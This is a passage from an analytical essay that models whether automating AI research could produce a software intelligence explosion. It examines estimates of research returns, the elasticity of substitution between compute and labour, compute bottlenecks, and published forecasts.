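The same figures cast doubt on g_K. Spending that rises from $5 billion to $9 billion grows 1.8× a year. For the quantity of compute to grow 3.7×, each dollar would have had to buy about twice as much as the year before. Growth in 2025 may have been below the average for the period. It seems to have picked up since. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including compute for its customers, which is roughly triple its 2025 budget. The formula assumes that inputs grow at a steady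 rate, which does not hold if they grow 1.8× in one year and perhaps 3× in the next.

### Computing power that runs AI researchers

AI companies now use a third input, the computing power that runs AI systems as research assistants. Cunningham and colleagues include it in their formula for the weighted average, with its own share of spending and growth rate, but they found no data on either. They leave it out of their calculation because its share was probably small in the period over which Ho and colleagues measured the 3× rate.

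OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026), the announcement of a new model, stated that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference, which means running AI models that write and test code, had grown 100-fold in six months. AI agents' use of tokens, the units of text that models read and write, had grown about 22-fold inside the company. OpenAI cautions that these figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

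OpenAI did not publish the share, but it must have started at 1% or less, because it grew 100-fold and can't exceed 100%. If it is now above 1%, it can't grow 100-fold again. A company whose mix of research inputs changes this quickly can't be on a steady growth path.

Cunningham and his co-authors infer that research effort must now be growing much faster than before. The increase in the agents' share of compute does not establish this by itself, because that compute was taken from other uses. Suppose that a company has 100 units of research compute and raises the amount for AI agents from 0.1 to 10 units. Experiments fall from 99.9 units to 90. Every unit costs the same, so the rise and the fall cancel out at each step when they are weighted by spending. Research effort grows only if the agents have improved and do more work per unit of compute, or if the company was using too few of them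 before. Both are plausible, and improvement in the agents is presumably why OpenAI moved the compute. But measuring the effect would require estimating how good the agents are, as well as how much compute they use.

A real acceleration in research effort would also make the estimate r = g_A / g_E too low for a while. In the Jones equation, software progress depends on the level of research effort, so it responds gradually when research effort starts to grow faster. Suppose that λ = β = 1, so that the true r is 1, and that g_E suddenly doubles from 1.1 to 2.2. At that moment g_A is still 1.1, so the ratio is 0.5. A year later the ratio is 0.9. Someone who applied the formula to OpenAI in the middle of 2026 could get a very low r only because software progress hadn't yet caught up.

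Spending on agents is already large enough to affect estimates of research effort. According to Gear Live (2026), OpenAI reported that by mid-August the median researcher among those using coding agents used more than $600 worth of tokens a day, and that the 90th percentile was over $7,000. Over 250 working days, these amounts come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. The true costs would be lower if OpenAI valued the tokens at the prices it charges customers. Even so, an estimate for 2026 that counts only people and experiments would omit an input that costs about as much as a good salary.

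eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI rose along with the use of agents and reached a record in August. But available compute also grew substantially, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

### Staff, outside research and prices

The staff figures for 2022–2025 come from PitchBook, a commercial database that counts all employees without separating researchers and engineers from sales or operations staff. Whitfill and Wu point out that this doesn't bias the estimate if the proportions stay constant. They probably didn't at OpenAI, which became a consumer business in these years and presumably hired many people to run it. If researchers had fallen from 70% of its staff to 40% over three years, their number would have grown by 1.9× a year instead of 2.3×, and r would be 1.01 instead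 of 0.96.

The estimate also leaves out research done outside the company, which makes r too low if Ho and Whitfill are right that this research has grown more slowly. Suppose outside research accounts for a third of the useful effort and grows by 35% a year. Total research effort would then grow at 0.87 instead of 1.15, and r would be about 1.27. The right weight for outside research is unknown, and the spending-share argument can't be used to set it, because OpenAI doesn't pay for the papers its staff read.

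Falling compute prices produce an error in the opposite direction. Ho and Whitfill derived g_K from spending, but compute grows faster than spending if a dollar buys more of it every year. If their 1.3 is growth in spending and a dollar bought 30% more compute each year, the true g_K would be about 1.56 and r would fall to 0.83.

A price index for research would solve this. Cunningham and colleagues show that research effort can also be calculated from the total research budget:

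g_E = g_spending − g_prices

Here g_prices is the growth rate of input prices, weighted by each input's share of spending. For example, if two thirds of the budget is spent on compute, whose price falls by 25% a year, and the rest on wages, which rise by 10% a year, the index falls by about 15% a year. No existing price index is suitable, because few other industries combine an input whose price falls so fast with one whose price doesn't.

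The data for such an index are rough, as Whitfill and Wu's dataset shows. They had reliable wage data only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI's years as a nonprofit, from 2016 to 2018. For the rest, they relied on job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. For compute, they used the rental price of the chips each company was probably using in a given year.

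Pay also reflects both the price and the quality of labor. Research effort stays the same if a company doubles a researcher's pay to keep a rival from hiring them, but it rises if the company pays double for someone twice as productive. A headcount doesn't capture that rise, and a measure based on spending has to be adjusted to exclude pay increases that add no effort.

### Figures that AI companies could publish

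Most of these problems come from missing data that the companies themselves have. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would like AI companies to publish, choosing figures that they think companies could share. The main items that bear on r are:

| Quantity | What outsiders have now | What companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | Uncertain compute estimates for models since 2024 | Training compute of new models, including post-training, and efficiency at several scales |
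| Staff | Total headcounts | Numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers |
| Experimental compute | Estimates for a few companies, mostly for one year | Spending by research area and over time |
| Compute for AI researchers | Growth figures from OpenAI, without levels | Spending by research area and over time |
| Total research budget | Estimates of the compute part for a few companies | Annual spending, with a price index that the company builds itself |
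| Data | Almost nothing | Annual spending on data |

The first row is the most useful for estimating the historical value of r, because the rate of software progress is the largest source of uncertainty. The figures on staff and budgets would help most if they covered several years, since growth rates can't be calculated from even a detailed breakdown of a single year.

Cunningham and his co-authors also suggest ways to measure ε without assuming that companies spend their money well. A company could give research teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress, though this would be expensive. Using AI agents instead of people would be cheaper. The cheapest method would be to ask research managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

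Companies may have to disclose some of the financial data. Denain and Wu found their best information on compute spending in the documents companies must publish before selling shares to the public, and they expect more when OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX go public.

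## Whether experimental compute limits the gain from AI researchers

AI companies' staff and compute have grown together, so past estimates of r show how much progress came from having more of both. If AI systems took over research on a fixed stock of chips, cognitive labour would multiply while the compute for experiments stayed the same. Extra researchers may not achieve much if they all have to wait for the same chips. The threshold r > 1 does not account for this limit, because it is based on the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to labour alone.

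### The Cobb-Douglas case

The Cobb-Douglas function is a standard way for economists to combine two inputs. Applied to research, it is

E = K^ε · L^(1−ε)

With this function, 1% more experimental compute always raises research effort by ε%, and 1% more cognitive labour always raises it by (1−ε)%, however lopsided the mix becomes. Suppose that AI systems supply all the labour, so that L = c · A, where c is the compute that runs them. If K stays constant, the Jones equation becomes

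(dA/dt) / A = θ · A^(−β) · K^(ελ) · (c · A)^((1−ε)λ)

The exponents of A add up to (1−ε)·λ − β. Progress accelerates only if this sum is positive, which means

(1 − ε) · λ/β > 1

The previous section put compute's share of research spending at about two thirds. With ε = 2/3, r has to exceed 3, or equivalently, r divided by three has to exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill found that all of their estimates fall below 1 after this division. Their figure of 0.96 for OpenAI becomes 0.32. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their highest estimate, for language models, as 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Dividing by three lowers it to 0.63, with a range of 0.36 to 1.07, which puts nearly all of the range below 1.

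The compute share barely affected r itself, but it matters a lot here. The table uses Ho and Whitfill's growth rates for OpenAI.

| Compute share (ε) | r | (1−ε) · r | Software progress needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 15× a year |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.32 | about 30× a year |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.23 | about 115× a year |

Ho's best guess of 10× a year for all of training falls well short of 30×, although his 80% interval extends to 50×.

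A company could also move chips from running AI researchers to running experiments. This doesn't change the threshold, because in the Cobb-Douglas case the best split gives experiments the same fraction of the chips however efficient the software becomes.

### Complements and substitutes

Cobb-Douglas assumes a particular answer to the question of how easily labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function allows σ to take any positive value:

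E = [ε · K^ρ + (1−ε) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K and L are multiples of their starting values, so both begin at 1. As σ approaches 1, the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas.

If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, and ρ (rho) is negative. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and research effort approaches a ceiling of ε^(1/ρ) · K. Once effort stops rising, progress slows as it does with a fixed human staff, even if r is high. Acceleration would then require a negative β, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

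The height of the ceiling depends on both σ and the compute share:

| σ | ρ | Maximum research effort if ε = 1/2 | Maximum research effort if ε = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2× | 1.5× |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.7× | 2.8× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32× | 7.6× |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024× | 58× |

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson assumes a compute share of one half (ε = 1/2). He finds it implausible that unlimited numbers of superhuman AI researchers would speed up software progress less than 10-fold, and somewhat implausible that they would do so less than 30-fold, because they could run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and optimize every part of the software. He infers that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. With a compute share of two thirds, the same reasoning puts ρ between about −0.12 and 0, so his argument requires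 labour and compute to be even closer to Cobb-Douglas than he says.

Estimates from outside AI are lower. Epoch AI cited a σ of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing, and argued that complementarity of this strength would end a software explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimated how much US research capital, from computers to telescopes, and research labour contributed to patent applications between 1968 and 2019, and found a σ of 0.7 to 0.8. They concluded that a shortage of equipment holds research back more than a shortage of ideas does.

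Davidson gives several reasons not to apply such figures to AI. Economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, but automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. In Growiec and colleagues' data, too, capital per researcher only about doubled in half a century. Longer-run estimates of σ tend to be higher because producers have time to reorganize their work around whatever has become abundant, and AI researchers might do this in days. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster.

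If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes and ρ is positive. The labour term eventually dominates the formula, so research effort becomes proportional to L and the original threshold of r > 1 applies again.

It doesn't return immediately, though. Labour's elasticity starts at 1 − ε whatever σ is, so r has to exceed 3 at the start in every case. After that, the required r depends on σ. The table shows the r needed for acceleration as cognitive labour grows, with ε = 2/3 and experimental compute held constant. The last column uses one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

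| Cognitive labour relative to the start | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10× | 6.4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 100× | 15 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 1,000× | 40 | 3 | 1.03 |

With r = 1.5 and σ = 2.58, progress would slow until cognitive labour had grown about tenfold, and then speed up. A slowdown soon after automation therefore wouldn't rule out an explosion later.

Tadepalli shows another way acceleration can occur despite complementarity. In his model, research consists of many tasks with a σ of 0.61 between them, and the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. AI progress keeps shrinking the share of those tasks, which raises the limit they place on progress. Acceleration occurs in 49% of his simulations. But he explicitly leaves out experimental compute, which AI systems cannot replace the way they take over human tasks. He estimates returns for efficiency of 1.07,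 with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, so even the upper end is below the 3 that Cobb-Douglas would require.

### Two estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ for AI companies directly. Their dataset on four companies, introduced in the previous section, has 27 observations, each of one company in one year. They inferred σ from the way the companies responded to prices. If w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute, the cheapest mix of inputs satisfies

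ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over the decade, so the slope of a regression of compute per employee on relative prices gives σ. Whitfill and Wu gave each company its own constant so that lasting differences between companies would not distort the result.

In a second version, researchers need "near-frontier" experiments, whose size grows with that of the company's largest models. The input is then research compute divided by training compute. This also changes the input's price, because a near-frontier experiment gets more expensive whenever training runs grow faster than compute gets cheaper.

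The same facts can imply that researchers and compute are substitutes or complements, depending on how compute is measured. Suppose wages stay flat, the price of compute halves, and a company responds by using four times as much compute per researcher. If the input is raw compute, σ = ln 4 / ln 2 = 2, so the two are substitutes. Now suppose training runs became eight times as large over the same period. The company can run only half as many near-frontier experiments per researcher as before, and each costs four times as much. If the input is the number of those experiments, σ = ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5, so the two are complements.

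With raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the underlying data. With near-frontier experiments, they estimate it at −0.10, with corresponding standard errors of 0.18 and 0.42. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. The first estimate is more than two standard errors above 1, and the second is more than two below.

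The table shows how the estimates change with the sample and the data, with the larger kind of standard error in brackets.

| Version | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

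The raw-compute estimate is within one standard error of 1 using data from 2020 onwards, and below 1 with adjusted prices. It is therefore less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they call these results qualitatively similar.

The adjusted version assumes that software efficiency doubles every eight months and treats this as a further fall in the price of compute. But better software also lets the same chips do more work, so it should raise the quantity of compute in the equation as well as lower its price. Making both changes moves the estimate towards 1 but not past it. If all the variables followed steady trends, the corrected figure would be about 1.5, so the 0.89 is weak evidence for complementarity.

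The near-frontier estimate has a more serious flaw. Whitfill and Wu assume that research compute is a third of training compute in every year, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The estimate therefore depends on how headcounts moved with prices and training compute. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make it badly wrong.

The raw-compute version has better data, but Whitfill and Wu point out that if it were correct, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. AI companies also bought more chips not only because chips were cheap but because larger models worked better, which would look like easy substitution in the raw-compute regression. Cunningham and colleagues fairly call the findings inconclusive, but the findings do show that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

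### When better software makes experiments cheaper

Davidson's most important reply to the compute objection is that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. To include this, replace K with A · K in the Cobb-Douglas function:

E = (A · K)^ε · (c · A)^(1−ε) = A · K^ε · c^(1−ε)

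Research effort is again proportional to A, so the threshold returns to λ/β > 1. This holds for any σ in the CES function because both inputs grow in proportion to A. Even if they are perfect complements, neither becomes scarce enough relative to the other to limit research effort.

There is a catch, however. If better software makes experiments cheaper for AI researchers, it also made them cheaper for the human researchers in the historical data. Past research effort then grew faster than the estimates assume, because effective experimental compute grew at g_K + g_A instead of g_K. On a steady path, the corrected ratio is

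λ/β = g_A / (g_E + ε · g_A)

where g_E is the growth rate of research effort without the correction. For OpenAI this gives 1.1 / (1.15 + 0.73), or about 0.58 instead of 0.96. For language models, Ho and Whitfill's 1.89 falls to about 0.84. Both are below 1.

The correction cancels the benefit of the reply exactly. Requiring the corrected λ/β to exceed 1 is the same as requiring

(1 − ε) · g_A / g_E > 1

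which is the Cobb-Douglas condition from before. Software would still have to improve about 30-fold a year. The reason is that the original estimate of r already includes the help that cheaper experiments gave to human researchers, so anyone who adds this help to the forecast without removing it from the estimate counts it twice. The reply makes more difference if labour and compute are complements, because it removes a ceiling that would otherwise stop acceleration at any r.

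The compute needed per experiment might also fall more slowly than the compute needed to run an AI researcher. Many experiments consist of training models, while AI researchers run on inference, and training and inference efficiency need not improve together. Suppose that each 1% rise in A reduces the compute needed per experiment by only 0.5%. With ε = 2/3, λ/β would have to exceed 1.5 in the Cobb-Douglas case. If researchers and experiments are complements, it would eventually have to exceed 2, because the slower-growing input would limit the growth of research.

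### If only near-frontier experiments count

The reply fails if researchers learn only from near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu explain that better software increases effective research compute and effective training compute by the same factor, so the ratio between them doesn't change. If a company keeps training the best model it can, better software wouldn't let it run more near-frontier experiments.

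Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed over the past ten years, and it didn't. The number of these experiments that the world can run fell over that period because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. His evidence is about the whole world, though, and a single company may have kept up its own number of large experiments by spending more.

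If the number of near-frontier experiments has stayed constant, as Whitfill and Wu assume, and labour can't replace them at all, then research effort in the Jones model has been constant too. Steady software progress is then possible only if β = 0, in which case progress on a fixed stock of chips would continue at a steady exponential rate. The claims that constant near-frontier experiments have capped research effort and that ideas have been getting harder to find can both be true only if software progress has been slowing.

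In a milder version, labour and near-frontier experiments combine in Cobb-Douglas form. Past research effort then grew only through labour, at 0.28 a year (a third of 0.85), so λ/β is about 3.9. The table compares three assumptions about what researchers need besides labour, all using Ho and Whitfill's growth rates and ε = 2/3.

| What researchers need besides labour | Past growth rate | On fixed compute with AI researchers | (1−ε) · λ/β, or λ/β if experiments get cheaper |
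|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 1.3 | Constant | 0.32 |
| Experiments that get cheaper with better software | 2.4 | Grows with A | 0.58 |
| A constant number of near-frontier experiments | 0 | Constant | 1.3 |

Only the near-frontier assumption passes the test, even though sceptics use it to argue against an explosion. If compute contributed nothing to past growth in research effort, labour must have been very productive, and multiplying it would have a large effect. This result depends on the Cobb-Douglas form, because complementarity between labour and compute would again limit the gain. But it shows that any assumption about experiments used in a forecast must also explain the historical record.

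### How large experiments have to be

There is little direct evidence on whether experimental compute limits the gain from AI researchers. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute went into developing each. Half of them would still have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. Among the innovations that took significant resources, compute requirements doubled every year.

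Training runs grew faster than that, by 4× to 5× a year since 2010, according to Cunningham and colleagues. If that growth had continued for five years while development needs doubled annually, training runs would have grown at least 1,000-fold and development needs 32-fold. The experiments behind new ideas would then have shrunk at least 30-fold relative to frontier training runs, which counts against the view that only near-frontier runs are informative.

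But Barnett counts all innovations equally. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain in efficiency to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. They warn that such innovations may look modest in small experiments, so researchers may not recognize them without using a lot of compute. If most progress is of this kind, a limit on compute could slow it substantially.

But a small experiment only has to show which method is better, not the full size of the gain. In the small experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, for instance, transformers already outperformed the older LSTM networks, so a company with few chips could have made the right choice without knowing how valuable it would become. Choosing is harder when a method's advantage appears only in large experiments and it does worse in small ones.

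People also draw opposite conclusions from the broadly similar speeds at which hardware and software have improved. Training compute has grown 4× to 5× a year, and the usual estimate for software efficiency is 3× a year. One explanation is that researchers depend on new chips for their experiments, so software progress would stop soon after compute growth did. Another is that both grew because investors put more money and people into AI, so software could keep improving without more chips. Scale-dependent methods, which make measured software efficiency rise whenever compute grows, could also explain part of the match. These explanations fit the record equally well because staff, chips and software all grew at once.

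### Experiments that would decide the matter

Separating the effects of labour and compute requires changing one without the other. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much software progress they make. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to estimate σ.

Such a trial would need very large differences between groups. Suppose ε = 2/3 and a company doubles the labour on a project without adding compute. Research effort rises by 20% if σ is 0.5, by 26% if σ is 1, and by 30% if σ is 2.58. Software progress is too noisy for a trial of normal size to tell these apart. With 100 times the labour, research effort is multiplied by 1.5, 4.6 and 20 respectively, and even a rough measurement could distinguish them. No company can hire 100 times as many people for a trial, which is a good reason to use AI agents instead. Cunningham and colleagues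 propose this as a cheaper option. Their suggested survey of research managers has a similar weakness because it asks about doubling each input. The answers would help to estimate ε but would provide little information about σ.

The interviews in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* come closer to the right question. AI researchers guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster with abundant AI labour and limited compute, and stressed how uncertain they were. Treated as ceilings on research effort, with a compute share of two thirds, these guesses imply σ between about 0.63 and 0.88, which would make labour and compute complements. However, the researchers were imagining a particular scenario, not an unlimited supply of labour.

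A test of whether small-scale results transfer would be simpler in principle. Researchers would rank many new methods using small training runs, then repeat the comparison at larger and larger sizes to see whether the ranking holds. Ho and Whitfill point out, however, that checking the last step requires a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

No trial published in 2026 appears to have randomized compute budgets. The closest work is by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It had AI agents try to beat a record of about 86 seconds in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR measured the agents' "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people and agents would achieve the same improvement. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated very roughly that a 1% improvement by people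 costs $2,500. The agents' horizons were between $0 and $3,000, so people were the better investment at larger budgets.

Experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost in most of the six runs. This is close to the compute shares of AI companies, but METR thinks its setup was inefficient, because the agents had constant access to 32 H100 chips on four machines and probably ran more experiments than they needed. METR also didn't vary labour and compute separately, so the runs can't identify σ.

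*TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose experiments when compute is deliberately limited. One AI system chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent runs them on a single H100 chip. The first system has 120 hours but only 40 hours of chip time, and the benchmark compares its choices with those of human experts. Every run has the same budget, so the benchmark measures judgement but not how far judgement can substitute for compute. Repeating it with 4, 40 and 400 hours of chip time, and with AI systems of different ability, would show how much compute better judgement can replace.

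## What the estimates imply for automated AI research

Besides r, a forecast requires today's rate of software progress, a value of λ, and an assumption about how much research effort jumps when AI systems take over the research. These inputs can matter as much as r.

### A tenfold faster pace

Chan and colleagues calculate that software would improve ten times as fast as it does now about a year and a half after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 31% and takes 76% as long as the one before. Reaching ten times the current pace takes log₂(10) / 0.39, or about 8.5, doublings. They round this up to nine and assume that the first takes 4.5 months, for a total of 17 months. Software would then improve as much in about five weeks as it now does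 in a year.

A formula makes it easier to see what this result depends on. Let g be the growth rate of A. On fixed compute, g is proportional to A^(λ−β), so

dg/dt = (λ − β) · g²

If g₀ is the growth rate at the start, the solution is

1/g₀ − 1/g = (λ − β) · t

When g reaches 10 · g₀, the left side is 0.9 / g₀, and therefore

t = 0.9 / ((λ − β) · g₀)

A doubling time of 4.5 months corresponds to a growth rate of 1.85 per year, which makes t about 15 months. Chan and colleagues get a figure two months longer because they assume the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, although progress already speeds up during it. In the formula, A becomes infinite less than two months after the tenfold point.

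The next table changes one input at a time. "Same r" means that λ/β stays at 1.39.

| Inputs | λ − β | g₀ | Time until the pace is tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' values | 0.39 | 1.85 | 1.2 years |
| Software progress of 10× a year | 0.39 | 2.30 | 1.0 years |
| Software progress of 3× a year | 0.39 | 1.10 | 2.1 years |
| λ = 1, same r | 0.28 | 1.85 | 1.7 years |
| λ = 0.39 (the chess value), same r | 0.11 | 1.85 | 4.5 years |
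| r = 0.73, λ = 1.40 | −0.53 | 1.85 | never |

The choice of λ is the weakest part of the calculation, since Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic. With the λ value from chess, the pace increases tenfold only after 30 doublings of software efficiency, about a billion-fold improvement. With λ = 1.40, it does so after a 370-fold improvement. A low λ therefore also requires r to stay constant over many more doublings.

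The last row uses the lower end of the 90% interval for computer vision, which runs from 0.73 to 2.09. The pace would halve in about a year at 0.73 and grow tenfold in eight months at 2.09. Chan and colleagues also give an interval of 0.38 to 2.71, evidently for reinforcement learning, so only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. They don't calculate how these intervals would affect the year-and-a-half figure.

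They acknowledge that the result assumes no other bottlenecks. If experimental compute is one, with the two-thirds share from the previous section, λ − β becomes 1.40/3 − 1.01, or −0.54, and progress slows from the first day. Training time could be another. At ten times today's pace, software efficiency would double every two weeks, but Chan and colleagues note that a frontier training run can take three months or more. Efficiency would double about six times during a three-month run. Companies could keep improving an existing model through post-training, or use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training runs, but nobody knows how much either would help.

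### A sudden jump in the workforce

The calculation starts from today's pace, which assumes that AI systems would initially do only as much research as the people they replaced. The same paper estimates that they would do vastly more. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, whereas frontier companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues put the plausible range at 2 million to 200 million, assuming that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's.

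In the Jones equation, a workforce J times as large makes progress J^λ times as fast, immediately. If software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, the new doubling times would be:

| Increase in the workforce | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900-fold | 9 days | 2.3 days | 3.7 hours |
| 10,000-fold | 3.4 days | 13 hours | 20 minutes |
| 1,000,000-fold | 13 hours | 50 minutes | 12 seconds |

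Twelve seconds is not enough time to run an experiment, so something is wrong with the equation at this end of the table.

If even part of such a jump were real, it would matter more than whether r is above 1. Suppose r is below 1, so that progress slows down after the jump. The pace falls back to what it is today only when A has risen by a factor of

J^(r / (1 − r))

After a 10,000-fold jump in research input, with r = 0.5, progress slows to today's pace once the software is 10,000 times as efficient. With r = 0.8, that happens after a 10^16-fold gain. In the first case, if λ = 0.5, β = 1 and software now improves 3× a year, the 10,000-fold gain takes 1.8 years, even though progress slows throughout. At today's pace it would take 8.4 years.

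The problem is assuming that λ stays constant when the workforce grows 10,000-fold overnight, which is far outside the range of the historical data. Chan and colleagues refer to Philip Trammell's *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (2026) on this point.

The idea of a bound is easy to add to the Jones model. Here is a minimal version, as an illustration. Suppose that at any moment there are only so many useful things to work on, and that better software opens up more of them. Measure A and research effort as multiples of their starting values, and let the most effort that anyone can put to use be M · A^κ. If the AI workforce is larger than this, the surplus achieves nothing, and the growth rate is proportional to

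M^λ · A^(κλ − β)

As a result, a company's progress is at first only M^λ times as fast as before, however many AI researchers it runs. With M = 30 and λ = 0.6, that is 7.7 times as fast, whether the workforce grows 900-fold or a millionfold.

It also changes the threshold, because progress accelerates only if κ · r is above 1. If κ is 1, useful work expands as fast as the AI workforce, and r still only has to exceed 1. If κ is 0.5, r has to exceed 2. If κ is zero, the amount of useful work is fixed and progress slows for any positive β. Neither κ nor M can be estimated from historical data if human research never came near the bound.

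A little evidence suggests that today's AI systems do run into a bound of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the agents in METR's NanoGPT runs found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. A better agent might have found more, which would correspond to a positive κ. But this was a single contest in which people had already removed most of the easy inefficiencies, and a whole research programme offers more to do.

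### A simulation with a jump and a ceiling

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) directly estimates how much the jump would speed up software improvement. In its scenario, a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its compute stays fixed. Cognitive labour therefore grows 900-fold.

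Five AI researchers answered this question directly, and their answers implied a speed-up of about 10×. When they estimated each source of the gain separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, their figures implied 28×. Interviewees for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, estimated how much slower researchers would be with a tenth of the compute, and their answers implied 21×.

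In a simple version of the Jones model, having 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, speeds up progress by 15×. This version gives labour and experimental compute equal weight (ε = 0.5) and sets λ to 0.6. The extra researchers contribute 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8×, because they get in one another's way. Thinking faster doesn't cause this interference, so it contributes 30^0.5, or 5.5×.

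Forethought estimates a range of 2× to 32×, with a median of 8×. This is lower than most of these figures because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements by then.

The simulation's r measures the return to cognitive labour alone, or (1−ε) · λ/β in the notation of the previous section, so progress accelerates when it exceeds 1. Forethought starts from the figure for computer vision and adjusts it five times:

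| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, researchers only | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI systems more capable (× 2) | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves too (× 1.45) | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing (× 9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before automation arrives (− 0.5) | 1.2 |

The fifth row adjusts for algorithms that researchers could discover only because they had ever larger computers to test them on. OpenAI measured progress in computer vision at a fixed level of capability, which excludes these gains, and found a doubling time of 16 months instead of nine. Forethought therefore multiplies r by 9/16.

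The final estimate is close to the initial one only because large adjustments in opposite directions happen to cancel. The adjustment for capability, for example, is a factor of 2, a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Using 1.7 gives a final estimate of r = 1.0, while using 2.5 gives r = 1.5.

The adjustment for experimental compute looks too small. If compute has half the weight, as the simulation assumes, and had grown as fast as the number of researchers, holding it fixed should cut r by half rather than a quarter. The chain of adjustments would then end at 0.8. Forethought chose the smaller cut because the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models hasn't grown, and because post-training depends less on large experiments. The first reason is in dispute, as the previous section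 explained.

Because of this uncertainty, the simulation draws r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6. It also draws (1−ε) · λ, the effect of more parallel labour on the pace of progress, from a range of 0.15 to 0.6, with a median of 0.3.

#### How the ceiling works

In the plain Jones model r is constant, but here it falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at a ceiling beyond which software can't improve. So progress accelerates only for the first 1 − 1/r of the doublings to the ceiling, where r is the starting value. If r starts at 1.2, this is the first sixth.

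Forethought puts the ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the first systems that can automate AI research. One of the estimate's two parts is the gain from matching human learning. A person learns with about 10^24 operations over a lifetime, and such a system might take 10^28 to train, so this gain would be about four orders of magnitude, give or take two.

The other part is the gap between human learning and the best possible learning, which Forethought puts at 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years. By the scaling laws for language models, that is far too little data for its size. People also spend most of their time learning things unrelated to AI research, and the brain's learning rule has to work with slow, local signals. Forethought guesses a factor for each of these inefficiencies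 and several others, then lowers the top of the total range from 14 orders of magnitude to 10 in case it has counted some gains twice. It describes the remaining uncertainty as massive.

How r falls as software approaches its ceiling is also a guess. It could fall sharply while software is still far from the ceiling if later gains need huge experiments, or it could hold up until software is near it.

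#### The results

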